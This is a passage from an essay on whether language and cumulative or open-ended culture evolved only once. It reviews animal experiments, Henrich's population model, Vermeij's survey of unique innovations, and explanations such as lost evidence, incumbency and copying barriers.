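Multiplying probabilities can also mislead if one ability appears on the list twice. Suppose copying sounds and enjoying practice each have a 1 in 20 chance of evolving, and always evolve together. The chance of getting both is then 1 in 20, but someone who lists them as separate parts of vocal learning and multiplies will get 1 in 400. A theorist can make language look as improbable as they like by dividing it more finely and treating the pieces as independent.

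Evidence from other animals suggests that the links between the parts of language are limited. Elephants and dolphins learn some of their sounds, live long and are highly social, but neither is known to have recursive syntax.

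## Did cumulative culture evolve only once?

Besides language, the ability people most often credit to humans alone is cumulative culture, or culture that builds on itself. A child born today inherits writing, steel and vaccines, none of which one person could have invented from scratch. As with language, the number of origins depends on whether we count traditions, cumulative culture, or the open-ended culture known only in humans.

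### Traditions and ratchets

A tradition is a behaviour that animals learn from one another and that persists in a group. Buskes (2016), in *Light Will Be Thrown*, notes that even fish and insects have traditions. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that human culture differs because it works like a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone invents a crude tool and others copy it, perhaps unchanged for generations, until someone improves it and others copy the improved version. Because the group keeps each improvement, the next improver starts where the last one finished. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, added that this process produces skills no individual could invent alone, such as making arrow poison in the Kalahari or surviving an Arctic winter.

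Researchers have since used "cumulative culture" in many senses. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) sorted the definitions into core and extended criteria. Under the core criteria, an animal changes its behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that performance keeps improving. Fashions in baby names don't qualify, because a new name is no better than an old one. Eating hard-boiled eggs, which meerkat pups learned from adults, doesn't qualify either, because no meerkat improved on the behaviour.

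The extended criteria cover what else happens in human culture:

- Later inventions depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic.
- One line of invention branches into several. Hunters, for example, developed both the bow and the spear-thrower.
- Separate lines recombine, as they do in most modern patents.
- An invention acquires a new use. Shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges first made for cathedral and castle doors.
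- An invention creates a new goal. Cars gave manufacturers a reason to improve rubber tyres.

Mesoudi and Thornton knew of no other species that met any of the extended criteria. They treat Boyd and Richerson's point about individual invention as a result of cumulative culture, not as part of its definition. Experimenters have nevertheless tested that point separately. Some animal studies examine whether a behaviour improves over generations, and others test whether animals can learn from one another what they fail to discover alone.

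### Shorter routes home

Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, released homing pigeons 8.6 kilometres from their loft near Oxford. A pigeon that flies alone soon settles on its own route, usually an indirect one, and keeps to it. In each of ten chains, one bird flew home twelve times alone and then twelve times with a partner that had never visited the release site. The researchers then removed the first bird, paired the second with another newcomer, and continued this way for five generations. For comparison, other pigeons made sixty flights either alone or with the same partner throughout.

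By the end of the fifth generation, the chains' routes were 1.2 kilometres shorter than at the end of the first. Over the same period, the lone birds shortened theirs by only 0.05 kilometres, and the permanent pairs lengthened theirs by 0.04 kilometres. Each newcomer made its pair less efficient at first, but the pair typically went on to beat the previous generation's best. Routes were also more alike within a chain than between chains, which suggests that the birds passed on information.

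Mesoudi and Thornton accept that this experiment meets all four core criteria. The only other animal study they accept is a 2009 experiment on zebra finches by Olga Fehér and colleagues. Finches that grow up without hearing adult song sing abnormally. When young birds learned from these isolated singers, and later birds learned from those pupils, the song became close to normal within a few generations. In both experiments, the change has a fixed end point. A pigeon can't find a shorter route than a straight line, and Sasaki and Biro acknowledge that their birds' routes became more efficient but no more complex.

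The birds may also need little cognitive ability to improve their routes. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reports that simulated navigators shorten their routes in the same way without sophisticated communication or thought. Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, looked for the least demanding mechanism that could reproduce the real birds' results. One simple possibility is averaging. Suppose an experienced bird's route bends too far west, and a newcomer is as likely to err east as west. A compromise between them will tend to be straighter than the old route. The newcomer remembers the compromise, which is then averaged with the next newcomer's errors. A chain of five generations draws on the errors of five birds, while a permanent pair can average only two birds'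 errors, so the comparison with permanent pairs doesn't rule out averaging.

The pigeons can still qualify with a simple mechanism, because the core criteria don't specify one. But this makes the criteria look easy to meet, and if they are, many lineages have probably met them unnoticed. Large migratory animals are likely candidates. In 2018 Brett Jesmer and colleagues reported that bighorn sheep and moose released into unfamiliar country mostly did not migrate, and that their populations took decades to develop migrations that follow the spring growth of plants. The evidence for social learning is indirect, because nobody could watch which animals learned from which over that time.

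Japanese macaques are a more disputed case. In 1953 a young female named Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to wash off the sand. Within a decade, macaques were washing their potatoes in the sea between bites, perhaps for the flavour. Schofield, McGrew and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, present this as evidence of cumulative culture that earlier reviewers had overlooked. In one of those reviews, Lewis Dean and colleagues counted a tradition as cumulative only if it became more complex and went beyond what one individual could invent, and none of the non-human species they covered met both criteria. The potato washing changed in several steps, but a single clever macaque could plausibly have invented each one.

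### Learning what nobody in the group invented

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a puzzle box with sugar solution under a rotating lid. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third for 24 days, but no bee opened one. Even trained demonstrators would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a reward under it, which they later removed.

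Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes each. Five learned to open the box, though none had ever received a reward for pushing the blue tab. This is good evidence that bees can learn socially a behaviour they very rarely, if ever, discover alone. It is not evidence of repeated improvement, because humans designed the solution and the bees did not refine it.

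The complexity of the learned behaviour is also in doubt. All five successful bees had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned to open the box. The successful bees may therefore have learned a single long push that ended in sugar, which is easier than connecting an unrewarded step with a later reward. With so few bees, the difference could also be due to chance.

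van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave a harder problem to 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push the drawer shut. About 75 balls lay nearby. No chimpanzee managed it in three months, although both groups wanted the peanuts enough to break the lid off once.

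The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successful attempts. The order in which they learned matched the record of who had watched whom, and explanations without social learning received less than one percent of the statistical support. But one chimpanzee, Renate, saw the machine work 406 times and never operated it.

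The result challenges the hypothesis, defended by Claudio Tennie and others, that apes don't copy know-how. On this view, each species has a "zone of latent solutions", a range of behaviours that its members can invent individually under the right conditions. Watching another ape may draw attention to a place or an object, but each ape works out the technique for itself. Supporters cite captive chimpanzees that began cracking nuts with no one to copy.

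Supporters of the hypothesis could answer that three months without success doesn't prove the chimpanzees couldn't discover the skill. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes how some chimpanzees in a group without a trained model eventually discovered an entire tool-making technique. Supporters could also say that the chimpanzees learned only that balls belong in the drawer, a fact about the machine that the hypothesis allows apes to pick up. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) provides some support, reporting that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn stone-tool making under six kinds of social learning. However, four animals are a small sample, and striking sharp flakes from a stone takes more physical skill than putting a ball in a drawer.

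Whichever side is right, the peanut machine tests only one part of the ratchet. The chimpanzees passed on an invention that humans had given them, and they had no way to improve it. In 2012 Dean and colleagues gave chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle with three successive stages, each with a more desirable reward. The chimpanzees and capuchins failed to build on the first stages to reach the highest, while many of the children succeeded, often by helping one another.

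### Chimpanzee toolsets

Wild chimpanzees may have built up techniques without human help. In parts of the Congo, they use a stout stick to open a way into an underground termite nest and then fish out the insects with a thinner stem. This toolset looks like an older technique with a step added. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of that history in chimpanzee genes.

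Researchers used genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities to work out which populations had been in contact in the past, according to Scientific American. They compared these links with records of 15 foraging behaviours, which the Inquirer describes as falling into three levels: those that need no tool, a simple tool or a toolset. The University of Zurich reports that where a toolset occurred at one site and a simpler version at another, genetic markers showed that females had once migrated between them. Migrating females could have carried the simple technique, and later chimpanzees could then have extended it.

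If this history is right, chimpanzees meet the extended criterion that later inventions depend on earlier ones, which would supersede Mesoudi and Thornton's 2018 verdict. But nobody saw the extra steps appear or knows their order. Populations that exchange migrants also exchange genes and may live in similar places, so shared genes or environments could explain why populations in contact have similar tools. Tennie's side could add that if any chimpanzee can invent each tool, it might combine them without any cultural history. Andrea Migliano, one of the senior authors, accepts that chimpanzees accumulate little culture, which she attributes to their social hierarchies, limited migration between groups and lack of speech.

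Gunasekaram and colleagues trace the beginnings of cumulative culture to the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans. If so, human cumulative culture, as defined by the core criteria, did not originate separately from that of chimpanzees. Cumulative culture in pigeons almost certainly had its own origin, since most of the lineages between birds and apes show no sign of it. By these criteria, cumulative culture therefore evolved at least twice, and probably more often.

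### Is human culture unique because it never has to stop?

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal culture can accumulate and look for another difference between it and human culture. They compare human culture with animal culture, epigenetic inheritance (in which offspring inherit chemical marks that affect how genes work without changing the DNA sequence) and parental effects (in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its young). All three can accumulate changes and pass them on accurately, so neither accumulation nor accurate copying explains why human culture is so powerful. After considering seven other explanations, Morgan and Feldman attribute its power to the range of variation open to it, which has no evident limit.

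Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of leafcutter ants. A young queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the cultivated fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. The ants therefore inherit something outside their own genes that has accumulated changes. But this is a poor example of culture in the sense used here, because much of the change is in the fungus's genes rather than in what the ants have learned. Humpback whales are a better example, since their songs spread between groups and can become more complex. Morgan claims that all such systems eventually reach limits, while human culture "can accumulate but then it never has to stop".

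He suggests that the difference comes from how people plan. To make porridge, a cook has to gather the equipment, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the result, and each of these goals has steps of its own. If animals find it hard to imagine long sequences or goals within goals, their traditions can vary only within a narrow range. People can keep adding steps and subgoals, so there is always another procedure to try.

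One might suspect that researchers have simply moved the boundary to keep humans unique. They once said that only humans had culture, then that only humans had cumulative culture, and now that only humans have open-ended culture. Any species is unique if described in enough detail, as the elephant is for its fingered trunk. The proposal was not entirely new either. Mesoudi and Thornton had already written about the open-endedness of human culture, and *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had asked what remains distinctive about humans if cumulative culture is not.

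But a finer description can still be informative if it identifies a difference with large effects. Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving a technique that relies on a given set of natural phenomena from finding ways to exploit new ones. For instance, a better-balanced spear still depends on the strength of an arm, whereas a bow stores energy in bent wood. Improvements to the spear will run out, as the pigeons' improvements did, but each new phenomenon allows its own series of improvements. This difference would help explain why humans live almost everywhere on land, while pigeons with better routes otherwise live like other pigeons. The boundary between cumulative and open-ended culture therefore isn't arbitrary, although moving it there was more a reclassification of known facts than a discovery.

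The claim that human culture has no ceiling is harder to support. Nobody can observe a process that never stops, and our ancestors made much the same kind of stone handaxe for more than a million years. In Mesoudi's model in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011), each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so the time and effort of learning may slow accumulation down. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) also questions the usual evidence for growing complexity. A rising number of important scientific contributions, for example, does not show that technologies become more complex. The record does support the claim that human culture has gone much further than any other and has not yet reached an obvious limit.

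Morgan's explanation also affects how many one-off innovations there are to explain. Goals nested within goals resemble the nested phrases of human syntax. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on cumulative culture lists compositionality among the abilities that open-ended culture may require, along with creating new goals and reasoning by analogy. If one ability underlies both syntax and open-ended culture, they should count as a single innovation.

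### Skill and the number of learners

Open-ended culture could also be unique without any special mental ability behind it. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in which learners with the same brains gain or lose skill depending on the size of their population.

In Henrich's model, each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, but a few do better through a lucky guess or a fortunate mistake. Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The most common result lies a distance α below the skill of the person copied, and β measures how widely the results spread.

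If *N* people draw their results from this curve, the best of them will lie on average β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The peak is itself α below the old expert, so the new expert differs from the old one by −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*) on average. The next generation copies the new expert, and its mean skill shifts by the same amount. Therefore, for each generation,

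change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Copying losses pull skill down, and the occasional lucky learner pulls it up. More learners make it likelier that someone will be very lucky. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even population:

*N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is five times β, the break-even population is e^4.423, or about 83 learners. For a skill that is harder to copy, α might be eight times β, which raises the break-even population to e^7.423, or about 1,670. The table shows the change per generation, in units of β, for different population sizes.

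| α/β | Break-even population | 50 learners | 500 learners | 5,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 | −0.5 | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | −3.5 | −1.2 | +1.1 |

A group of 500 would thus keep improving at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one. Henrich used this to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The few thousand people who lived there stopped making bone tools and catching fish, among other things, while people on the mainland kept more elaborate technology. In Henrich's account, the Tasmanians were as able as their neighbours but had too few people to learn from.

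In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size does not explain such changes. They objected first that the model works only under implausible conditions. Learners must identify and copy the best expert in the whole population, but people in small-scale societies often learn from their parents. If everyone copied their own parent and all parents had equally many children, the mean would change by −α + 0.577β regardless of population size, and a skill with α/β of 5 would decline everywhere.

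They also objected that the predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic record. Most comparisons of recent hunter-gatherers had found no clear relationship between population size and the number or complexity of tools, and some had found that environmental risk was a better predictor. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because other food served them better. The main evidence for the predictions was Michelle Kline and Boyd's 2010 comparison of ten Oceanic societies, which found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones.

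Henrich and several colleagues replied that the relevant number is how many people share ideas, which a census of one band or tribe does not measure. That is fair, but it makes the model harder to test, since archaeologists can rarely tell who shared ideas with whom. Laboratory work gives the model more support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reports that cumulative culture is more likely in larger groups, and in groups with only partial contact between them. These experiments show that group size can matter when people copy successful solutions, but they can't show that population size determined what happened in Tasmania. On that question, Vaesen and colleagues have the stronger argument.

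### A small difference with a large result

Even if population size explains few historical cases, the model shows that a small difference in copying ability can produce an abrupt difference between species. If two species each have 100 learners per generation, the break-even value of α/β is 0.577 + ln 100, or about 5.18. Suppose one species copies slightly less well, with a ratio of 5.3, and the other slightly better, with a ratio of 5.1. The first loses about 0.12β of skill per generation until it is left with what its members can discover for themselves. The second gains about 0.08β per generation, or roughly 80β after 1,000 generations.

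The two species' copying differs by about 4 percent, yet one has an elaborate craft and the other has none. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that a great mental leap separated them. A gradual increase in group size, contact between groups or accuracy of copying could take a lineage across the threshold in the same way. The fact that only one living species has open-ended culture is therefore weak evidence that its origin required an improbable mutation.

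However, the model does not reach open-ended culture. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that it has only one skill and one measure of success, so it meets the core criteria but none of the extended ones. It explains how accumulation could start, a step pigeons can already manage, but not why humans keep finding new things to accumulate.

The sharp threshold also depends on α staying constant, but copying losses probably grow as a skill becomes more difficult. Skill would then rise only until losses cancelled gains. A slightly better copier would stop only slightly higher, so two similar species would end up with similar cultures. The abrupt difference could return if inventions can be combined, because going from ten techniques to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Mesoudi and Thornton report that models with recombination often produce exponential growth in the number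 of cultural traits, which would magnify a small early advantage.

Luck could still matter even if there was a threshold. Human ancestors may have needed an unusual run of conditions to stay above it, such as several neighbouring groups remaining in contact through a harsh climate. The contingency would then lie in the history of populations rather than in a rare mutation. A threshold also leaves open why so few other lineages came close to it. Boyd and Richerson suggest that better copying brings little benefit to an animal whose neighbours know nothing difficult enough to be worth copying.

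## What besides improbability could make a trait appear only once?

A trait can be likely to evolve and still turn up only once, so the single known origins of recursive syntax and open-ended culture don't show that either was very unlikely. Other lineages may have evolved the trait and died out without leaving evidence. The first lineage to evolve it may have kept others from doing the same, or may have changed the world so much that nothing could evolve it again. Under each explanation, we would expect the trait to be missing at different times and places, so we can check them against the history of language and culture.

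### Vermeij's survey

*Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij (2006), compared 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique with 55 that evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, the unique ones included the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language, and the repeated ones included eyes, ears, multicellular bodies and the injection of venom.

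Unique and repeated innovations differ in age. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports that most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old and names language as the exception. Turtles and feathered animals are also much younger than that, so language can't be the only exception. But the general pattern is clear, and Vermeij thinks it comes from lost evidence, because other lineages that evolved an older innovation have had more time to disappear.

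An innovation that evolved ten times could come to look as if it had evolved once if most of the groups that evolved it died out. Vermeij looked at groups that had separately evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently. One such innovation is the labral tooth, a spike on the lip of the shell that helps some marine snails attack prey and has evolved many times. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 percent contained five species or fewer, and groups that small die out easily. Two origins can also merge in the record if they occurred in closely related lineages or close together in time, because later genetic changes eventually erase the differences between them.

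Vermeij concluded that if the history of life were replayed, it would follow a similar course with different species. In his view, photosynthesis, seeds, mineralized bones and even language are so useful that they would evolve again, at other times and in somewhat different forms.

The pattern may also have causes other than lost evidence. Some of the old innovations, such as the genetic code, are foundations that every later organism inherited, so they had to come early. Vermeij's later work also suggests that the beginning of a group's history is unusual. According to UC Davis, he and Tracy Thomson traced 96 mollusc traits to their first appearance and found that 46 arose in the first 96 million years and only 50 in the following 444 million. That is about one new trait every 2 million years at first and one every 9 million years afterwards. Vermeij now says that events in the earliest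 stages are unique and that later ones tend to repeat. If that holds generally, the apparent uniqueness of ancient innovations may be partly real.

The lost-evidence explanation fits language worst, because language is the youngest innovation on the list and evidence of other recent origins has had the least time to vanish. So Vermeij's prediction that language would evolve again depends mainly on how useful it is. But language would presumably be useful to dolphins too, and they haven't evolved it. Usefulness can explain why a trait spreads after it has arisen, but we can infer little from it about how hard the trait is to evolve.

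### Second origins that left no trace

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) extend Vermeij's argument in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They challenge the view, based on physicist Brandon Carter's argument about timing, that humans exist only because life got through several extremely improbable steps. Supporters of this view usually look for steps that happened once, and every published list compared in the paper includes the origin of *Homo sapiens* or of human intelligence. Mills and colleagues point out that a step can appear to have happened only once for reasons other than improbability.

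Their best example is the origin of plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis. More than a billion years ago, a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium and kept it. That cell's descendants include over 500,000 species of land plants. Biologists long treated this as a one-off event, until they recognised that a lineage of amoebas, *Paulinella*, had done much the same with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. The amoeba makes proteins that the bacterium needs and transports them into it, which is a hallmark of a true cell part rather than a separate organism living inside the cell.

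Plastids evolved at least twice, but the second origin is known from only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, they might have left no fossils, and palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised any fossils as evidence of a second origin. We know about this origin only because it happened recently enough to have survivors.

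The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who compiled an early list of improbable evolutionary steps in 1986, wanted to exclude traits that many lineages had evolved and lost. They proposed counting only traits that depend on many genes, because the descendants of a lineage that lost such a trait would probably still show signs of it. This rule helps when a lineage survives without the trait, as whales survive without legs, but not when the whole lineage dies out and leaves no descendants to examine.

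No one has found any hint of a second language outside the human family, but an earlier one could have vanished like this. Speech doesn't fossilise, so nobody can rule out an animal with language in the age of the dinosaurs. Mills and colleagues even suggest that if an industrial civilisation had existed in the past half-billion years, its traces might be missing or hard to tell from natural ones. But almost any trait could have had an earlier origin that left no trace, and that possibility is no reason to think that language did. The *Paulinella* case is persuasive because biologists found the second origin.

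A more serious possibility is that language also evolved separately in an extinct hominin, a species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Several kinds of hominin lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens*, and none of them survive. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates generally. We can't tell from the genetic evidence whether Neanderthals spoke, let alone whether they began to do so separately. If they or another extinct hominin did, language would have two origins, but we would see only one among living species.

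But two origins among hominins would not show that language is likely to evolve in other animals, because the two lineages would have started with nearly the same hands, brains and social lives. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes research by Conte and colleagues showing that the same genetic changes recur less often in lineages that separated longer ago. A separate origin of language in Neanderthals would be good evidence that the last steps were easy for a late hominin, but not that language is likely to evolve in crows, elephants or dolphins.

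### When the niche is already taken

Incumbency could also explain why a trait appears only once. The first lineage with an innovation occupies the niche it opens up, meaning the new resources and way of life, and a newcomer fails because it has to compete with a lineage that has been improving for ages. Charles Darwin used this idea to explain why life doesn't keep starting afresh. He wrote in a letter that the chemical beginnings of a new organism would today be "instantly devoured or absorbed".

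*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) describes how such blocking could happen in one case. Phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy, has evolved in only two forms. Plants, algae and some bacteria use chlorophyll, while other microbes use retinal, a pigment attached to a single small protein. Both forms evolved billions of years ago, and no third has appeared since.

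The core of the chlorophyll machinery alone weighs at least five times as much as the whole retinal protein, and the machinery usually has extra pigments that funnel light inwards. For each particle of light it absorbs, it typically pumps two to four protons across a membrane, which is how the cell stores the energy, while the retinal protein pumps one. The chlorophyll system therefore does better in dim light. In bright light it soon reaches its limit, and a cell gains more by making many retinal proteins, which take fewer resources to build.

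Burnetti and colleagues calculated the best possible chlorophyll and retinal designs at light levels from near darkness to more than full sunlight. The two were equally good at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a tenth of full sunlight. Chlorophyll was better below that level and retinal above it, both per unit of light and per unit of protein. In the ocean, retinal is unusually common above a similar light level, which is an independent check on the model.

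A third system would start out crude. At every light level it would compete with an established system already close to the best design of its kind, so natural selection would eliminate it before it could improve. Burnetti and colleagues infer that phototrophy and other rare innovations could be much easier to evolve than their rarity suggests. The calculation strongly supports the claim that newcomers would lose, but it doesn't show whether any ever arose, and a system that died out early would have left no record.

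The genetic code may also be a case of blocking, though through a different mechanism. Early organisms swapped genes freely, as bacteria still do. An organism with a different code could not have used its neighbours' genes properly, so according to UC Davis, no later variant could have spread.

Applying incumbency to language requires evidence that other species were on the way to developing it and that humans stopped them. The only plausible rivals are again the other hominins. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory, but researchers still debate whether modern humans caused this. Climate and the small size of Neanderthal groups may have mattered more. Even if humans did drive them out, that doesn't show that the two were competing over language, or that Neanderthals would otherwise have developed it.

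Incumbency can't explain why other animals didn't evolve language earlier, because an incumbent can only block those that come after it. Even on a generous estimate, hominins have had some form of language for perhaps two million years, while mammals and birds have been the dominant large land animals for about 66 million. For about 97 percent of that period, there was no speaking species to block them.

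Geography also counts against the idea that competition from humans kept other animals from developing recursive syntax or open-ended culture. Capuchins, which crack nuts with stones, evolved in South America, where no human lived until a few tens of thousands of years ago at most. People reached New Caledonia only about 3,000 years ago and Hawaii later still, so the islands' tool-using crows had millions of years without humans. None of these animals developed either trait.

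It is also unclear whether a speaking animal would compete with us if it lived differently. Chlorophyll and retinal have coexisted for billions of years because each is better at a different light level. Similarly, a talking ape on land need not exclude a talking whale. Humans now occupy or control so much of the planet that incumbency may well prevent a second origin of language, but it does not explain why language did not evolve earlier in another lineage.

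### Pulling up the ladder

An innovation can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, call this "pulling up the ladder". Unlike incumbency, in which later lineages are outcompeted, it prevents them from starting to evolve the trait, even in places where the first bearer is absent.

Life is the clearest candidate. It probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, where the chemicals it was built from could accumulate. Later organisms evolved photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which permanently changed the atmosphere. Living things adapted, but the original chemistry could no longer happen in the open. Life might therefore have been very likely to arise on the early Earth, even if it is practically impossible for it to arise again now.

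Bains and Schulze-Makuch give plastids as another possible example, since a plant ancestor that already had a plastid had no use for a second one. But this effect was limited to lineages that already had plastids. *Paulinella*, an amoeba outside those lineages, acquired its own a billion years later.

Humans have changed the conditions in which another species might develop language or culture, by hunting many large animals to extinction and breaking up the forests where the other apes live. This could matter for culture in particular, because the migrating females that Gunasekaram and colleagues credit with spreading chimpanzee techniques must now cross farmland and roads. If chimpanzees were slowly building up their traditions, we may have ended the process without noticing.

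But this explanation has the same gap as incumbency. Forest clearance on this scale began within the last few thousand years, so it can explain why chimpanzees might not develop open-ended culture in the future, but not why they or their relatives didn't do so during the millions of years before.

A simpler explanation is that the conditions for language may have appeared only recently, and humans are the first to take advantage of them. Mills and colleagues argue something similar about the whole history of life. Oxygen in the air reached a level that humans could live with, a little over half of today's, only around 400 million years ago, so humans could not have evolved in the first 91 percent of the Earth's history. For language, the equivalent might be a large brain in a long-lived social animal. If such animals had become common only lately, one origin so far would be unsurprising.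 The strength of this explanation depends on how recent the conditions are. Whales, elephants and apes with fairly large brains have been around for millions of years, which is a short time in the history of life but far longer than our ancestors needed to get from an ape-like brain to speech.

### Nothing worth copying

The absence of language before humans, then, seems to need explaining. For culture, Boyd and Richerson's 1996 paper *Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare* proposes that there was little worth copying. Simple social learning demands little of an animal. A young animal that stays near its mother will meet the same foods and places, and will work out much the same habits for itself. Learning a new technique by closely watching someone else is more demanding, and Boyd and Richerson assume that it requires brain structures that reduce fitness unless they bring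 enough benefit. They ask whether natural selection would favour the first animals that had these structures.

The ability to copy others accurately is very useful when it is common but hardly worth having when it is rare. The first accurate copier lives among animals that learned everything by themselves, so it can copy only what one individual can find out in a lifetime, which it could probably have discovered anyway. Copying saves it a little effort but requires a brain that uses more energy. In a population of accurate copiers, the same brain gives access to skills that have improved over hundreds of generations.

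Boyd and Richerson's model tracks how animals learn in a changing environment, but a much simpler calculation shows why there is a barrier. Let *p* be the share of the population that can copy accurately and *c* the cost of being able to. Suppose that the benefit rises in a straight line from *b*₀, when no one else can copy, to *b*₁, when everyone can. The net advantage of a copier is

advantage = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)*p* − *c*

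If the cost lies between the two benefits, the advantage is negative when *p* is near zero and positive when *p* is near one. It changes sign at

*p** = (*c* − *b*₀) / (*b*₁ − *b*₀)

In an invented example, a lone copier gains 1 unit, a copier among copiers gains 10, and the brain needed for copying subtracts 2. The first copier is then 1 unit worse off than its neighbours, while a member of an all-copying population is 8 units better off than an animal that can't copy. The net benefit changes sign at *p** = 1/9, so natural selection will remove the ability if fewer than about 11 percent of the population have it and spread it to everyone if more do. The real threshold would be harder to cross, because a body of skill takes generations to build up even after there are enough copiers.

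Language may face the same kind of barrier, because a mutation that helps only with communication gives its first carrier little benefit, as in de Boer and colleagues' model.

Boyd and Richerson suggest that the abilities needed for accurate copying may have evolved for another purpose. An animal in a complicated society benefits from working out what others intend, and an animal that understands what another is trying to do can imitate it more easily. Selection would then favor the resource-intensive part of the brain before there was anything to copy. Copiers might also reach the necessary frequency by chance in a very small, isolated group, since two copiers in a band of 18 already make up one ninth of it.

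The height of the barrier depends on how much an animal must give up to copy accurately, which is uncertain. The pigeons, bumblebees and chimpanzees in the experiments on cumulative culture may lie below the threshold because their social learning is imprecise and demands little of them, as Boyd and Richerson would say. Or accurate copying may demand less than the argument assumes, in which case something else kept their traditions simple.

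A barrier, if real, supports the claim that the trait's occurrence was contingent, whereas incumbency weakens it. If 100 lineages each have a 5 percent chance of evolving a trait, and the first to do so blocks the others, the trait will appear in more than 99 percent of replays, but never more than once. If instead no lineage blocks another, but a barrier reduces each one's chance to 1 in 2,000, the trait will appear in only about 5 percent of replays, nearly always just once. Observers in a lineage that evolved the trait would typically see a single origin in both cases. But if their lineage had not evolved it, another almost certainly would have in the first case, and probably none would have in the second.

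The barrier is therefore a proposed source of the improbability rather than an alternative to it. Something unrelated to culture has to carry a lineage over the threshold, but that need not be a freak mutation. How contingent culture is then depends on how often such a thing happens. If complicated societies regularly produced animals that could read intentions well enough to copy accurately, many lineages would have crossed. Only one seems to have, so the route was either rare or longer than this account suggests.

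### Four more explanations, and how strict to be

Some traits are unique for reasons unrelated to rivals or barriers. Losos, who studied the Caribbean lizards, discusses many of them in his 2017 book *Improbable Destinies*. His best-known example is the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs, has a venomous spur and finds prey with a bill that senses electric fields. It lives in eastern Australia and has no counterpart elsewhere.

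A trait may appear only once because the environment it evolved in was also unique, which Nautilus offers as one explanation for evolutionary one-offs in general. Losos doubts that this explains the platypus, since streams and ponds are everywhere. It is more plausible for language, because only hominins faced their climates as apes that walked upright, made tools and shared food.

A second explanation is that natural selection doesn't always produce the best solution, even in the same environment, because it depends on which mutations occur, as with Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria.

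A trait may also appear only once because several solutions to the same problem work equally well. Darwin noticed this in orchids, which all rely on the same insects to carry their pollen. The early purple orchid sticks its pollen to an insect that brushes past, while a *Catasetum* orchid fires it at the visitor. Research on stickleback fish supports the idea. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2017 that feeding parts that work in several shapes have evolved less repeatably than the lower jaw, where one shape corresponds closely to one function. Many animals likewise use other means to solve problems that we solve with language. Honeybees direct one another to flowers with a dance, and wolves hunt together without language.

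When several solutions exist, we still have to explain why only one lineage evolved a particular one. The fourth explanation is an unlikely historical event that affected the outcome, such as an asteroid impact or the arrival of a few animals on an island. The four explanations often work together. For example, an improbable migration can put a lineage in a unique environment, or an improbable mutation can determine which of several good solutions it evolves.

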